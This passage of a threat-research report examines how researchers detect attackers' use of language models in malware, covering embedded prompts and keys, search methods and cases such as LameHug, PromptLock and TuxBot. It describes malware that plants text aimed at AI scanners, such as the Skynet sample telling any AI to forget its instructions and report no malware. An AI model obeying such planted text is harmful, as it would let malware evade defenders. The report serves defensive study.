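# Measuring real-world AI misuse from traces left in malicious software

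## Background: malware, language models and what is being measured

Malware is software written or adapted to harm the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, encrypt files so that the attacker can demand a ransom, or give an attacker control of the machine. A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to written instructions called prompts. Attackers have used these models since they became publicly available as chatbots in late 2022, and some have left traces of that use. A malicious file may contain a prompt, or a code comment that reads like a chatbot's explanation to a beginner. Occasionally, an attacker's server holds the record of an entire working session with an AI system. Researchers who study AI misuse collect these traces, or artifacts, to estimate how often attackers use language models and how much the models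 help them.

### How malware reaches researchers

Researchers count malware in samples. A sample is one malicious or suspected file, identified by its cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. A thousand identical copies of a file share a hash and count as one sample, but changing a single byte produces a new hash and therefore a second sample. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists seven samples of one ransomware program, FunkSec, whose developer compiled all seven within six days. The number of samples in a collection can therefore differ greatly from the number of attackers or attacks.

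Many samples come from public repositories, which are collections of files that many people contribute to and researchers can search. The best known is VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can upload a file, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services inspect it, and the uploader and the scanner companies receive the results. Paying customers can search the accumulated files and obtain harmful ones for study. VirusTotal also receives many files that aren't malware. Of 235 million files in one year of reports, 53% triggered no scanner, according to a summary by IMDEA Software (2023), a research institute that took part in the study. Those files include both harmless ones and malware that the scanners missed at first.

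Security companies also have telemetry, the records their products send back from customers' machines and networks. Telemetry can show that a file turned up on a real computer and whether the product blocked it. It gives a different picture of malware from VirusTotal. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), Kevin van Liebergen and colleagues compared a month of VirusTotal reports with the telemetry of one antivirus company. The telemetry covered 17 times as many files, 686.5 million against 39.8 million. Yet VirusTotal held 14.8 million files that at least four scanners flagged, while the company's product raised alerts on only 1.9 million malicious files. IMDEA Software also notes more ransomware and banking malware on VirusTotal, and more adware and similar nuisances on users' devices. The likely cause of these differences is that people upload files that worry or interest them, while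 telemetry records whatever is on a customer's disk. The data are from 2020 and 2021, before the chatbots, but that cause remains.

Incident response, the work of investigating a break-in and cleaning up after it, yields fewer samples than a repository but much more context about each one. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an incident on June 3. Huntress could also reconstruct the context that an isolated upload to a repository lacks: the intruder logged in remotely with stolen credentials, placed tools in a common Windows folder, ran the script to survey the network, and took data out through legitimate cloud services.

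Attackers expose the remaining material by accident, when they leave a server open to the internet or include a private folder in something they publish. Such an operational security failure can reveal drafts, notes and tools that no victim would have received.

Researchers write YARA rules to find particular samples among millions of files. YARA is a file-search tool, and a rule consists mainly of a set of text or byte patterns and a true-or-false condition that combines them. A researcher looking for AI artifacts might write a rule that flags every file containing both the web address of a model provider and the words "you are a helpful assistant". This rule would flag a student's homework project as well as malware, because a match shows only that the file contains the text. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, based on a 2025 conference talk, reports a search of this type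 in which almost all of the more than 7,000 matching files were harmless.

### Development use, runtime use and lures

Three invented files show the different things that people mean by "AI malware".

In development use, a language model helps to write or repair malware before anyone deploys it. For example, an attacker asks a chatbot for a script that copies every spreadsheet from a computer, pastes the error messages back until the script works, and saves the result as *collect.ps1*. The finished script never contacts a model. Increasingly, the attacker can leave the pasting to a coding agent, a language model that plans and runs commands and edits files, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

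A second attacker sends out *helper.exe*. The file contains an English sentence asking for commands that will find spreadsheets on a Windows computer, and a key, a password-like string that gives a program access to a model over the internet. When a victim opens the file, it sends the sentence to the model and runs whatever commands come back. This is runtime use, in which the malware itself calls a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a real program that works this way, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google's team had seen query a language model in a live operation. Other runtime samples have turned out to be proofs of concept, code written to show that a technique works and not to attack anyone. For example, PromptLock, which the security company ESET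 announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, came from university researchers.

The third file, *SmartChat_Setup.exe*, is disguised as a free AI assistant but installs a password stealer that a programmer wrote by hand in 2019. The mention of AI is only a lure to get people to click, and no model was used to make or run the malware. An attacker can combine the three, for instance by putting model-written code in an AI-themed installer.

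Published counts of AI malware use different definitions, so three careful teams could report one, two or three cases from the same three files. *AI Malware*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, defines the term as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI for its core development or its runtime behavior. That definition includes *collect.ps1* and *helper.exe* but not the fake assistant. The SentinelLABS researchers searched only for malware with a language model as a working component, which leaves only *helper.exe*. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples using rules broad enough to include all three files, and even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

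### Four questions

Readers of this evidence usually want to know four things, each of which takes more information to settle than the one before:

1. Did someone use AI here?
2. Who used it, and which model?
3. How common is such use?
4. How much did it help?

A good artifact can sometimes show whether someone used AI to make a particular file or carry out a particular attack. Identifying the user and the model requires a link from the file to a person, an account or a provider. The prevalence of AI use is the share of cases that involve it in a defined population, such as all ransomware attacks on hospitals in a given year. Researchers cannot calculate that share without a count of the whole population, however many AI cases they find.

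Uplift is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases in which people misused the company's Claude models, uses the word for the additional harm that AI made possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is difficult to measure because investigators can observe the attack that took place, but have to estimate what the same person would have done without AI.

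The script that Huntress recovered shows how little we learn from establishing that an intruder used AI. Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", where AD stands for Active Directory, the Windows system that keeps track of an organization's users and computers. It still had a placeholder where a server's name belonged, tried several fallback methods for one job, and printed its results in many colors. Huntress reasonably took these as hallmarks of a language model, but they don't identify the intruder or the company whose model wrote the code, and a single incident can't establish a rate of AI use. The uplift is also unclear. The intruder already held working credentials, and free tools for surveying Active Directory existed long before chatbots. The script would look the same whether the model saved an afternoon's work or made possible a step that this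 person could not have managed alone.

### Who wants the answers

AI companies use evidence of misuse to decide what their models should refuse and which accounts to close. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and report that the company then updated the classifiers that detect its highest-risk users. Google used its findings on PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompts Gemini to rewrite the program's own code, to update both Gemini's classifiers and the model itself. A company can act only on its own models and accounts, so it matters a great deal which model was misused.

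Defenders want to know whether they need new tools. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports on CAIRN, an open-source framework from Cisco's Talos research group that helps security staff hunt for malware that uses AI. Unit 42 found less cause for alarm, because only 12 of its 405 samples had appeared on its customers' protected computers, and existing methods caught them. Governments care most about prevalence and uplift, because the case for restricting a model or paying for new defenses depends on how much harm the technology adds.

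Laboratory tests measure what a model can do. Researchers give it a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record whether it succeeds. These tests do not show how attackers use models in practice, because attackers may not use a capability or may not have access to the model. In the accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 560 of the 832 users sought help with developing malware, while only 54 used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Test scores would not have predicted that ratio. The models that draw the most attention in testing are also not necessarily the ones attackers use. Anthropic found Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in its cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, although this finding covers only the misuse the company detected.

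The same gap exists in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, identifies the step from demonstrated capability to an estimate of risk as the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluations in this area mostly examine one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or lets novices do what they could not do before. In cybercrime, real attacks provide more direct evidence on this question.

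### Where the traces are found

Investigators find traces of AI use in four places, and the kind of use largely determines which of them is worth searching.

As SentinelLABS points out, malware that calls a model at runtime has to carry its prompts and some means of reaching the model, such as a key. These artifacts are often enough to identify the model. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, sends its requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A file like *collect.ps1* contains none of these artifacts, because its author had finished using the model before the attack began.

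To detect development use, investigators can look at the style of the source code, as Huntress did. Scripts suit this approach because they reach the victim as readable text. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run, normally discards the comments and much of the layout, and with them most of the style. Style is also weaker evidence than a prompt, because people write fussy, over-explained code too.

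The attacker's project files and logs hold more evidence than the finished malware. Fragments of them sometimes survive in the malware. For example, Unit 42 found file paths from the developer's computer in the FunkSec samples, with working names such as Darkzone and Darkfunk. The most informative material stays on the attacker's machine, especially the session logs in which a coding agent records prompts, replies and commands. Investigators who recover these logs can follow the work step by step. They can only get them if the attacker makes a mistake, so the attackers they learn about this way are likely to be careless.

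AI providers' records can show that an attacker used a model to develop malware, even when the finished file carries no trace of it. They can also expose an attacker's wider operation. For example, the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used them to disrupt the campaign. But a provider has records only for its own models and catches only some of the misuse on them, and a model run on an attacker's private hardware leaves no provider records. Providers also publish only a selection of the misuse they find. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they knew enough about each one to classify its techniques, and Anthropic warns that its case studies "aren't typical misuse".

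Coding agents are likely to make logs and provider records more important, because an agent that carries out an intrusion by typing commands into a victim's system may leave no malicious file there to collect. Four-fifths of the users in the study by Guru and colleagues had misused Claude Code, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

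## Prompts, keys and model calls inside malware

Malware that calls a model while it runs is easier to find than malware that a model only helped to write, because the file has to contain whatever the call requires. Most developers, including criminals, rent access to a commercial model instead of running their own. According to the internet infrastructure company Akamai, the program usually sends its request to a web address ending in "/v1/chat/completions", a format that OpenAI introduced and many other providers copied. The request contains a key, the name of a model and a list of messages, which include the prompt. The provider will normally reject a request without a valid key, and the model needs the prompt to know what to do.

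Antivirus products recognize much malware by fragments of its malicious code. If a model writes the commands afresh on every run, the file may contain no such code, and two runs on the same computer may do different things. But SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, saw that the file still contains the key and the prompt that produces the commands, usually in readable English, so defenders can look for those instead. The malware may also stop working when the model's provider cancels the key.

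### The SentinelLABS search

In their talk *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* at SentinelOne's 2025 research conference, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro presented two ways to search for such files, one by looking for keys and the other by looking for prompts.

Model providers' keys follow fixed patterns. At the time of the search, every current Anthropic key began with the same characters, and OpenAI's keys contained the word "OpenAI" encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The researchers wrote YARA rules for the major providers' patterns and ran them over a year of VirusTotal files. The rules matched more than 7,000 samples, which contained more than 6,000 different keys.

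Almost all of these samples were harmless. Some programmers leave a key in an app by mistake or don't realize that strangers can extract it, and internal company software sometimes ends up on VirusTotal by accident. About half of the matches were Android apps. Some of those were real malware but didn't use AI to carry out an attack. Rkor, for example, is ransomware that posed as an AI chat app to lure victims. Another app, "Medusaskils injector", copied an OpenAI key to the clipboard 50 times in a row, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

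The key rules were still a useful filter, because they reduced a year of VirusTotal files to a few thousand. To sort those, the researchers used a clue from the malware LameHug, also called PROMPTSTEAL. Its samples contain 284 different keys for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, probably so that the malware would keep working after the company canceled some of them. A legitimate app has little reason to contain so many keys, so the researchers grouped samples that shared keys and started with those that contained the most. The work was slow because someone had to find out what each group of files was for, but the researchers found a previously unknown program this way and named it MalTerminal.

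Searching for prompts was more productive. The researchers looked for the phrases and message formats that programs typically use to prompt a model, extracted the prompts, and had a language model score each one for malicious intent. They could then skim the highest-scoring ones. Their finds included tools for breaking into networks, imitations of the criminal chatbot WormGPT, and a program that gives a model secure code and asks for a version with a security hole.

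But the score depends on a prompt's wording, which can be similar for attack and defense. The same search found an assistant for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Attackers' prompts can also look innocent. LameHug's prompts tell the model to act as a Windows system administrator and ask for commands that collect information about a computer, a routine task for real administrators. SentinelLABS gives no error rate for the scoring. Its search shows that such programs exist, but estimating how common they are would require correcting for false alarms and misses.

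### What a search can miss

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a wider version of the same approach. CAIRN, the Cisco Talos toolkit, has up to 24 filters for finding candidate files, which cover provider addresses, Python libraries for working with AI, and the names of programs that run models locally, among other things. CAIRN works without the files themselves, using information such as text extracted by other tools, labels from antivirus scanners, and records of what each file did in a sandbox, an isolated computer where researchers run suspicious programs.

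CAIRN then sorts its findings into three tiers. To reach the lowest tier, a file only has to contain something related to AI, such as a provider's address. The middle tier requires a combination of artifacts that suggests operational use, and the top tier requires a match with the known fingerprint of a named malware family. Most of the harmless apps in the SentinelLABS search would have reached only the lowest tier.

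Few cases are known, even with better tools. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), Fetterman expected a boom in such malware when LameHug appeared in July 2025. When he reviewed the field about a year later, he found roughly nine named families, some of them research proofs of concept. He has since found about 20 more examples with CAIRN. Those numbers are a minimum, because a developer can avoid leaving readable prompts and keys in the file.

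The simplest obstacle is encoding. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a variant of LameHug that stores its prompt in Base64. An analyst can decode it in seconds, but a search for English phrases will miss it. Encryption can also hide the key and the provider's address. The program still has to decrypt them before it can make a call, so a sandbox may record the connection even when a text search finds nothing. CAIRN accepts such a record as evidence, but getting one depends on the malware running properly in the sandbox and reaching the call.

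Attackers may also send prompts to malware while it is running. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) analyzes a system for controlling infected Windows computers. The part that runs on the victim's machine includes a complete client for OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs use its models. The attacker sends a prompt from a control panel, the infected computer forwards it to OpenAI, and the answer goes back to the attacker, who can use this to analyze stolen data during the break-in. Searching the file for prompts would therefore find no fixed instruction to score, although the file does contain the code for contacting OpenAI.

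Malware that uses a model on the victim's own computer needs no commercial key, and no provider sees the request. In a separate study of two programs that call OpenAI models, Unit 42 reported that attackers still had great difficulty deploying local models on their targets' systems. It knew of no malware in the wild that used a local model to direct an attack. The software for running such a model would leave recognizable names behind, and CAIRN has a filter for them.

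An attacker who runs a model on a private server is more likely to escape notice. The malware contacts that server for instructions, as malware has done for decades, and the server queries the model. A researcher who has only the malware file can't tell whether the instructions come from a person, a fixed script or a language model.

### Traces that mislead

Some malware authors have begun to include prompts that the malware never sends to a model. These prompts are intended for the language models that security teams increasingly use to examine suspicious files.

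Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to use a prompt inside malware to prevent AI from detecting it. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a program that its author had named Skynet. It contained a clumsy paragraph telling any AI that examined the code to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions. The program seemed half finished. For example, it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point thought it looked like an experiment or a proof of concept.

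By 2026, attackers were using this idea in real attacks. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a decoy request for dangerous information, of the kind that language models refuse. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse to process the comment and never examine the malicious code. The comment had no effect on the attack itself, because computers skip comments when they run a script. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays a similar case in spyware written in JavaScript. Google also lists FRUITSHELL, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer and contains prompts aimed at AI security tools. It reports that attackers have used FRUITSHELL in operations.

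A search for prompts may flag all of these files, but they only show that the author expected an AI to read the code, not that the author used one. CAIRN has a separate filter for text aimed at AI analysts, but its definition of AI-integrated malware includes programs that target AI systems as well as programs that use them, so a count under that definition doesn't measure runtime use alone.

Network traffic can also mislead. While looking for malware that uses language models, Akamai's researchers found an ordinary remote-control program that contacted an address ending in "/v1/chat/completions", which imitated the address of an AI service. They had expected another case like LameHug, but the request contained no key, model name or messages, only disguised data about the victim's computer. The reply didn't follow the standard format either. It contained an encoded instruction for the program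 to carry out, such as taking a screenshot or deleting a file.

Akamai compared the request with traffic to 151 such addresses among its own customers. Developers sometimes changed a detail, such as writing "query" instead of the standard "messages", but every conversation resembled the standard format, while the malware's traffic did not. Akamai concludes that the attackers chose the address as camouflage, because network administrators now expect to see programs connecting to AI services. It adds that the attackers could in theory have had a model running behind the server, an uncertainty that applies to any private server.

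Akamai mentions SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators used OpenAI's API to pass commands to infected machines. A defender who sees a program connect to even a genuine AI company therefore has to find out what the program sent and what it did with the response.

### From a file to an attack

A file that contains its own prompt and the code to send it to a model is good evidence that the developer intended the program to use a model. The file alone doesn't show that the call works, that anyone has attacked a victim with the program, or that the model made any attack more effective.

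Malware that researchers report finding "in the wild" may never have been used in an attack. Check Point used the phrase for Skynet, an anonymous upload with no known victim. Developers, students and security testers all upload files to VirusTotal, so showing that an attack took place requires other evidence, such as a victim, an email that delivered the malware, or a server that was controlling infected machines.

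LameHug is interesting for its embedded prompts, and there is also evidence that it was used in a real attack. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national team for responding to cyberattacks, reported the malware in July 2025 and linked it to APT28. It had arrived in phishing emails, and Google's team also saw it in a live operation. According to Splunk, some copies posed as an AI image generator, and the script in one of them was written to produce images while a second process stole data in the background. Another version opened a decoy PDF aimed at a government body.

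People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a file alone. ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, by Raz, Putrevu and colleagues at New York University (2026), identifies it as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0. The first samples reached VirusTotal on August 25, 2025. According to the paper, PromptLock carries prompts in place of ready-made attack code. A model surveys the victim's files, writes scripts to steal and encrypt them, and composes a ransom note to suit the victim.

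Nothing in the prompts would have revealed that researchers wrote them. They include detailed warnings about programming errors, which SentinelLABS suspects the developers added after the model had produced faulty code. The warnings suggest serious testing, but a criminal developer would have had the same reason to add them. Researchers who want to demonstrate a threat convincingly have to build something that works, so their files will look much like a criminal's.

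MalTerminal, the program from the SentinelLABS key search, may be nearly two years older than PromptLock. It offers its operator a choice between ransomware and a reverse shell, which is a program that gives an attacker remote access, and has GPT-4 write the code. SentinelLABS dated MalTerminal from a web address in its file, which OpenAI retired in early November 2023. A developer would be unlikely to build a new program around an address that no longer worked, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the author probably wrote MalTerminal between those dates. Few malware samples contain such a useful clue to their age, though someone could have copied old code into the program later.

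SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had deployed MalTerminal or tried to sell it. Several related files are earlier or simpler versions of the malware. Others are a defensive tool called FalconShield, which uses GPT to assess whether a Python file is malicious and can write a report on it. The researchers think MalTerminal's author may have been building a proof of concept or a tool for authorized security tests.

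PROMPTFLUX, the program that has Gemini rewrite its code, was also still in development when Google found it. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team was scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini. The author kept uploading new versions, probably to see whether antivirus scanners would catch them. We can infer from those uploads that somebody was working on the program and cared about detection, but one developer's tests produced several samples. In February 2026 Google reported on a later family, HONESTCUE, which also calls a model at runtime, according to FIR Risk's *E79* (2026).

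*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, September 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, the most ambitious program in this group. Most malware of its type waits for an attacker to send commands, but CLOSEDQUORUM consults up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and takes whichever action gets the most votes. It is built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Talos never saw the whole process run because the public copy had placeholders instead of keys, though development copies showed how the malware's author would insert real keys when building the program.

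Talos had no confirmation that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack, but it connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. That connection makes it more likely that the malware had a criminal purpose and less likely that it was an academic exercise like PromptLock.

Talos found a control server running on the internet for NIK C2, the system that receives its prompts from the attacker. The name on the server's security certificate matched text inside the malware. Raghuprasad concludes with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is more than a proof of concept. The running server is stronger evidence than an upload to VirusTotal because someone had set the system up for use, but it doesn't show how many computers the server controlled or whether its operator ever used the AI command.

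These cases suggest that most of the known runtime malware had not reached victims when researchers described it. Unit 42 similarly found in its August 2026 survey that AI malware in general consisted mostly of proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' own submissions.

### What the model contributes

Malware can call a model successfully and gain nothing from it. The clearest example is a data stealer that Unit 42 examined in its study of programs calling OpenAI models. The malware asks GPT-3.5-Turbo to name a technique for avoiding detection, logs the answer, and never applies the technique. It also asks for a waiting time between one and five seconds and waits that long, but if the call fails it waits two seconds instead. A third call asks for the name of a method for disguising data, which the malware only logs.

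When the program sends the stolen data, it attaches a reassuring message from the model and labels the transmission as enhanced by a language model. It also logs the AI integration as "100% OPERATIONAL". But it sends the data to an address on the victim's own computer, which suggests that the author had only tested the program locally or never meant to use it. Unit 42 calls this use of the model "AI theater" and points out that the extra calls make the malware easier to notice. A search for malware that uses a model at runtime would still count this program as a match.

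The other program in that study uses GPT-4's answer to decide whether to proceed. It is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, in this case the attack-simulation tool Sliver. Before installing Sliver, it sends GPT-4 a description of the computer and a prompt to assess whether it is safe to continue. In a log that Unit 42 published, the model's first answer was no, because the program had failed to supply the necessary data. A later answer was also no, this time because of Sysmon, a monitoring tool that defenders use.

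Malware has made this kind of check for years with a simple list of programs to avoid, and such a list would have detected Sysmon too. Unit 42 sees two possible advantages in using a model. It might recognize a suspicious combination that no list covers, and defenders can't read the file to learn exactly what the attacker is avoiding. Both are plausible, but a model would have to be tested against a good list to show that it is an improvement.

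LameHug's model calls worked. Splunk intercepted the answers and reconstructed the commands that the malware ran. The commands used standard Windows tools to collect details of the computer and its user, then copy documents into one folder. The theft didn't depend on the model, since an experienced attacker could have written the same commands into the program in advance. The model may, however, have made the malware harder to recognize by varying the commands.

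Fetterman makes a stronger case for CLOSEDQUORUM. He argues that AI has so far mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, while a person still directed the attack. A program that chooses its own next step removes the need for that person, who has limited attention and needs to sleep. If such a program worked, one attacker could leave many break-ins running unattended.

How much the models would add depends on the choices they have. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists four: steal data, hide code inside another program, make the malware survive a restart, and move to other machines. The sample that Talos analyzed had no code for the last one. With so few options, a fixed sequence of actions might do nearly as well, and it would not depend on four companies' services. Fetterman names refusals, usage limits and badly formed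 answers among the weaknesses of the design. If every model fails to answer, the program waits and tries again.

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, October 2026) describes VOLTA, a data stealer that uses a model to rank a victim's assets by how easily the attacker could turn them into money, a job attackers usually do themselves. The program first steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, payment card details and access to online accounts, all without AI. It then sends a summary of the victim to the model, which returns a report with the ranking. The program has two other models in reserve, evidently because the developer expected refusals.

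Someone who steals data from thousands of people has to decide whom to exploit first, and an AI ranking of the victims could save some of the time spent reading through their files. But the AI stage is optional, and the attacker has the stolen data with or without it. To judge how useful the ranking is, we would need to know how often it is right and how the attacker would otherwise have chosen victims. We can't learn either from the malware file.

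## Signs in source code that a language model wrote it

Malware that a model only helped to write usually contains no prompt or API key, so analysts have to judge from the code itself whether a model was used. HP Wolf Security (2024), HP's security division, published one of the first such cases and noted that there had until then been little evidence of attackers using AI to write malicious code.

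HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) describes an attack that began with a French email attachment posing as an invoice. A chain of scripts then installed AsyncRAT, a free program for controlling someone else's computer. The analysts were surprised that the attacker had not tried to disguise two of the scripts. Comments explained what each line did, even in simple functions. Attackers usually want their code to be hard to understand, so HP thought it "highly likely" that this one had used generative AI. An HP press release (2024) also cites the native-language names of functions and variables as a sign.

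HP's argument that line-by-line comments are evidence of AI holds only if human malware authors rarely write them. That is a fair assumption about professionals, but less so about beginners who copy from tutorials, where code is commented to explain it to the reader, as it is in a chatbot's answer. Since AsyncRAT was already available for free, a model would at most have written the scripts that delivered it.

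### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' theorem gives this comparison a precise form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign given AI) / P(sign given human)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds that a model wrote the code are the odds before the analyst considers the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears in AI-written code divided by how often it appears in human-written code.

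Suppose, for illustration, that models wrote 20% of some type of malicious script, and that emoji appear in 30% of the AI-written scripts and 10% of the human-written ones. Emoji then have a likelihood ratio of 3, so finding them raises the odds that a model wrote the script from 1:4 to 3:4, or from a probability of 20% to 43%. A person would still be more likely to have written it.

Suppose that a pasted model disclaimer appears in 2% of AI-written scripts but only one in 10,000 human-written ones. The likelihood ratio is 200, so finding a disclaimer raises the odds that a script is AI-written to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. In this example, disclaimers are 15 times rarer than emoji in AI-written code, but they are much stronger evidence because people hardly ever include them in scripts they write themselves. The absence of a disclaimer barely changes the probability, lowering it from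 20% to 19.7%.

The probability that a model wrote a given script also depends on the prior, the share of all the scripts that models wrote. If that share were only 2%, the same disclaimer would raise the probability to about 80%. If it were 80%, emoji alone would raise it to 92%.

These numbers are invented. HP doesn't report real ones, such as how many human-written scripts in its collection have comments. The prior is also hard to set, because it is the prevalence of AI use, which people often hope to learn by counting signs. But the rule is useful even without exact figures, because it makes the analyst consider how a person could have produced the same signs.

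### Ranking the signs

If we ask that about the signs that analysts commonly cite, we get roughly this order:

| Sign | Strength | How else it could get there |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reasoning, or remarks to its user | Strong | Someone imitates a model |
| Leftover markers for web-search results | Strong | A chatbot supplied one passage but not the rest |
| Pasted safety disclaimer | Strong in an assistant's voice, weaker if generic | Authors of hacking tools write similar warnings |
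| Unreplaced placeholder name | Moderate | Someone copies from a manual or forum |
| Title that records repeated repair | Moderate | People label their own files this way |
| Unused function, or a description the code doesn't live up to | Weak to moderate | Unfinished work, boasting |
| Tutorial-style comments, tidy error handling | Weak | Good programming habits, legitimate AI-written code |
| Emoji, colored output | Weak | Taste |

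The strongest signs come from the chatbot conversation around the code. For instance, a chatbot that searches the web may mark its answer with references to the search results. The chat page turns these markers into links, but they can appear as odd strings of characters when someone copies the text elsewhere. A programmer has no reason to type such a string, but it shows only that the text around it came from a chatbot, and that text may be a single comment.

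Some disclaimers are stronger evidence of a language model than others. It is hard to think of another source for a sentence that explains what an AI assistant will and won't help with. But people who publish hacking tools were labeling them "for educational purposes only" long before chatbots existed, and models have learned from their code, so a generic warning could have come from a person or a model.

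Placeholders and titles that describe a repair suggest that someone used code without finishing or understanding it. Chatbots make this easy because they fill gaps with example names, and a user can keep pasting in error messages until the script runs. But people also copied code they didn't understand from forums and manuals, so these signs are only moderate evidence that a language model wrote the code.

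Tidy code is weak evidence that a model wrote a script, because teachers and employers have always asked for it and models learned it from people's code. Models now write many legitimate scripts too, which is a separate problem for companies such as Arctic Wolf that turn these signs into rules for searching large collections. Emoji in a script wouldn't show that it was malicious, even if they proved that a model wrote it.

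### TuxBot v3

The best evidence in any of the three main cases comes from TuxBot v3 Evolution, a toolkit for running a botnet, which is a network of hijacked devices. Attackers use this one to flood servers with traffic. Unit 42 obtained the complete source code and found that about 60 files start with the same warning that the code is for educational and authorized security research only. Unit 42 concludes that a model wrote the botnet code as requested but added the disclaimer, which the developer then failed to remove. That is plausible, but the wording is generic, and a programmer could have pasted it into 60 files in seconds.

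Other comments are much stronger evidence that a model wrote the code. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the developer left some of this reasoning in the files. One comment is about what to do if "the user" insists on "all exploits". Another reads, "I created them so I should know?" Others break off with "Wait" or "Actually", or mark a choice with "DECISION:". Programmers sometimes argue with themselves in comments too, but they don't refer to the person they are working for as "the user".

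The password code contains a more ambiguous sign. Its header and comments name Argon2id, a modern method for protecting stored passwords, but the code uses a different method and formats the result to look like Argon2id. Unit 42 calls this a hallucination, a false statement of the kind that language models produce with confidence. However, one comment explains that the code uses a substitute because the Argon2id library was missing. Human programmers also forget to update comments when they change code, although faking the output format is more unusual.

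Unit 42 also attributes most of TuxBot's bugs to the use of a model, but bugs are poor evidence of who wrote the code because people made similar mistakes before language models existed. In one case, the developer changed part of an encryption key but didn't update the separate tool that used the old key, so the program decrypted nine stored entries into garbage.

A model didn't write all of TuxBot. The developer borrowed from older botnets and a public attack toolkit, and imported a ready-made list of passwords. Several of the reasoning comments are about converting existing exploits into TuxBot's own format. They show that a model did the conversion, but people had already worked out the attacks.

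We know about these comments only because Unit 42 had the source code. Paganini (2026) reports in *TuxBot v3* that the disclaimer ended up in every compiled program. However, Unit 42 describes it only in the source files, and compilers normally discard comments. A researcher who had only the compiled sample submitted to VirusTotal in January 2026 would probably have seen none of the comments.

### The "FULLY FIXED" script

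Huntress analysts could rebuild the full script from the June 2026 intrusion because Windows had logged its text. The script contained nothing as explicit as TuxBot's reasoning, but Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls it "undeniably AI-generated".

They start with the title, which describes the script as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". They infer that the attacker pasted errors into a chatbot and eventually copied out a version that the chatbot had labeled as fixed. That fits how people program with chatbots, but the title also fits a script from a forum, where people advertise their work as "100% working".

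Huntress considers the placeholder its most glaring evidence. The script tries five ways to find the domain controller, the server that manages Active Directory. The last uses an example server name written into the code, which the attacker never replaced. This shows that the attacker ran the code without adapting it, but not whether the code came from a chatbot or someone else's template.

The analysts also think five methods for finding the server are too many. A person would normally choose the best one or two, whereas a model told to make sure the script finds the server might include every method it can generate. This is reasonable, though cautious administrators write fallbacks too.

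The script prints its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow, though the Huntress analysts say they like pretty output themselves. It also builds a formatted web page that summarizes the stolen data, and Huntress suspects that the model added this page without being asked. The page seems to me stronger evidence than the colors, because a human attacker would have had little reason to make one.

AI authorship is the most likely explanation for the script as a whole, but the evidence doesn't justify "undeniably". Even if a model wrote it, the intruder may have obtained the finished script from someone else.

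### Slopoly

IBM's X-Force research team was more cautious about similar evidence. In early 2026, it found a script on a server that a ransomware group had broken into. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes the script as "likely" AI-generated. The group used the script, which IBM named Slopoly, to keep its access to the server for more than a week.

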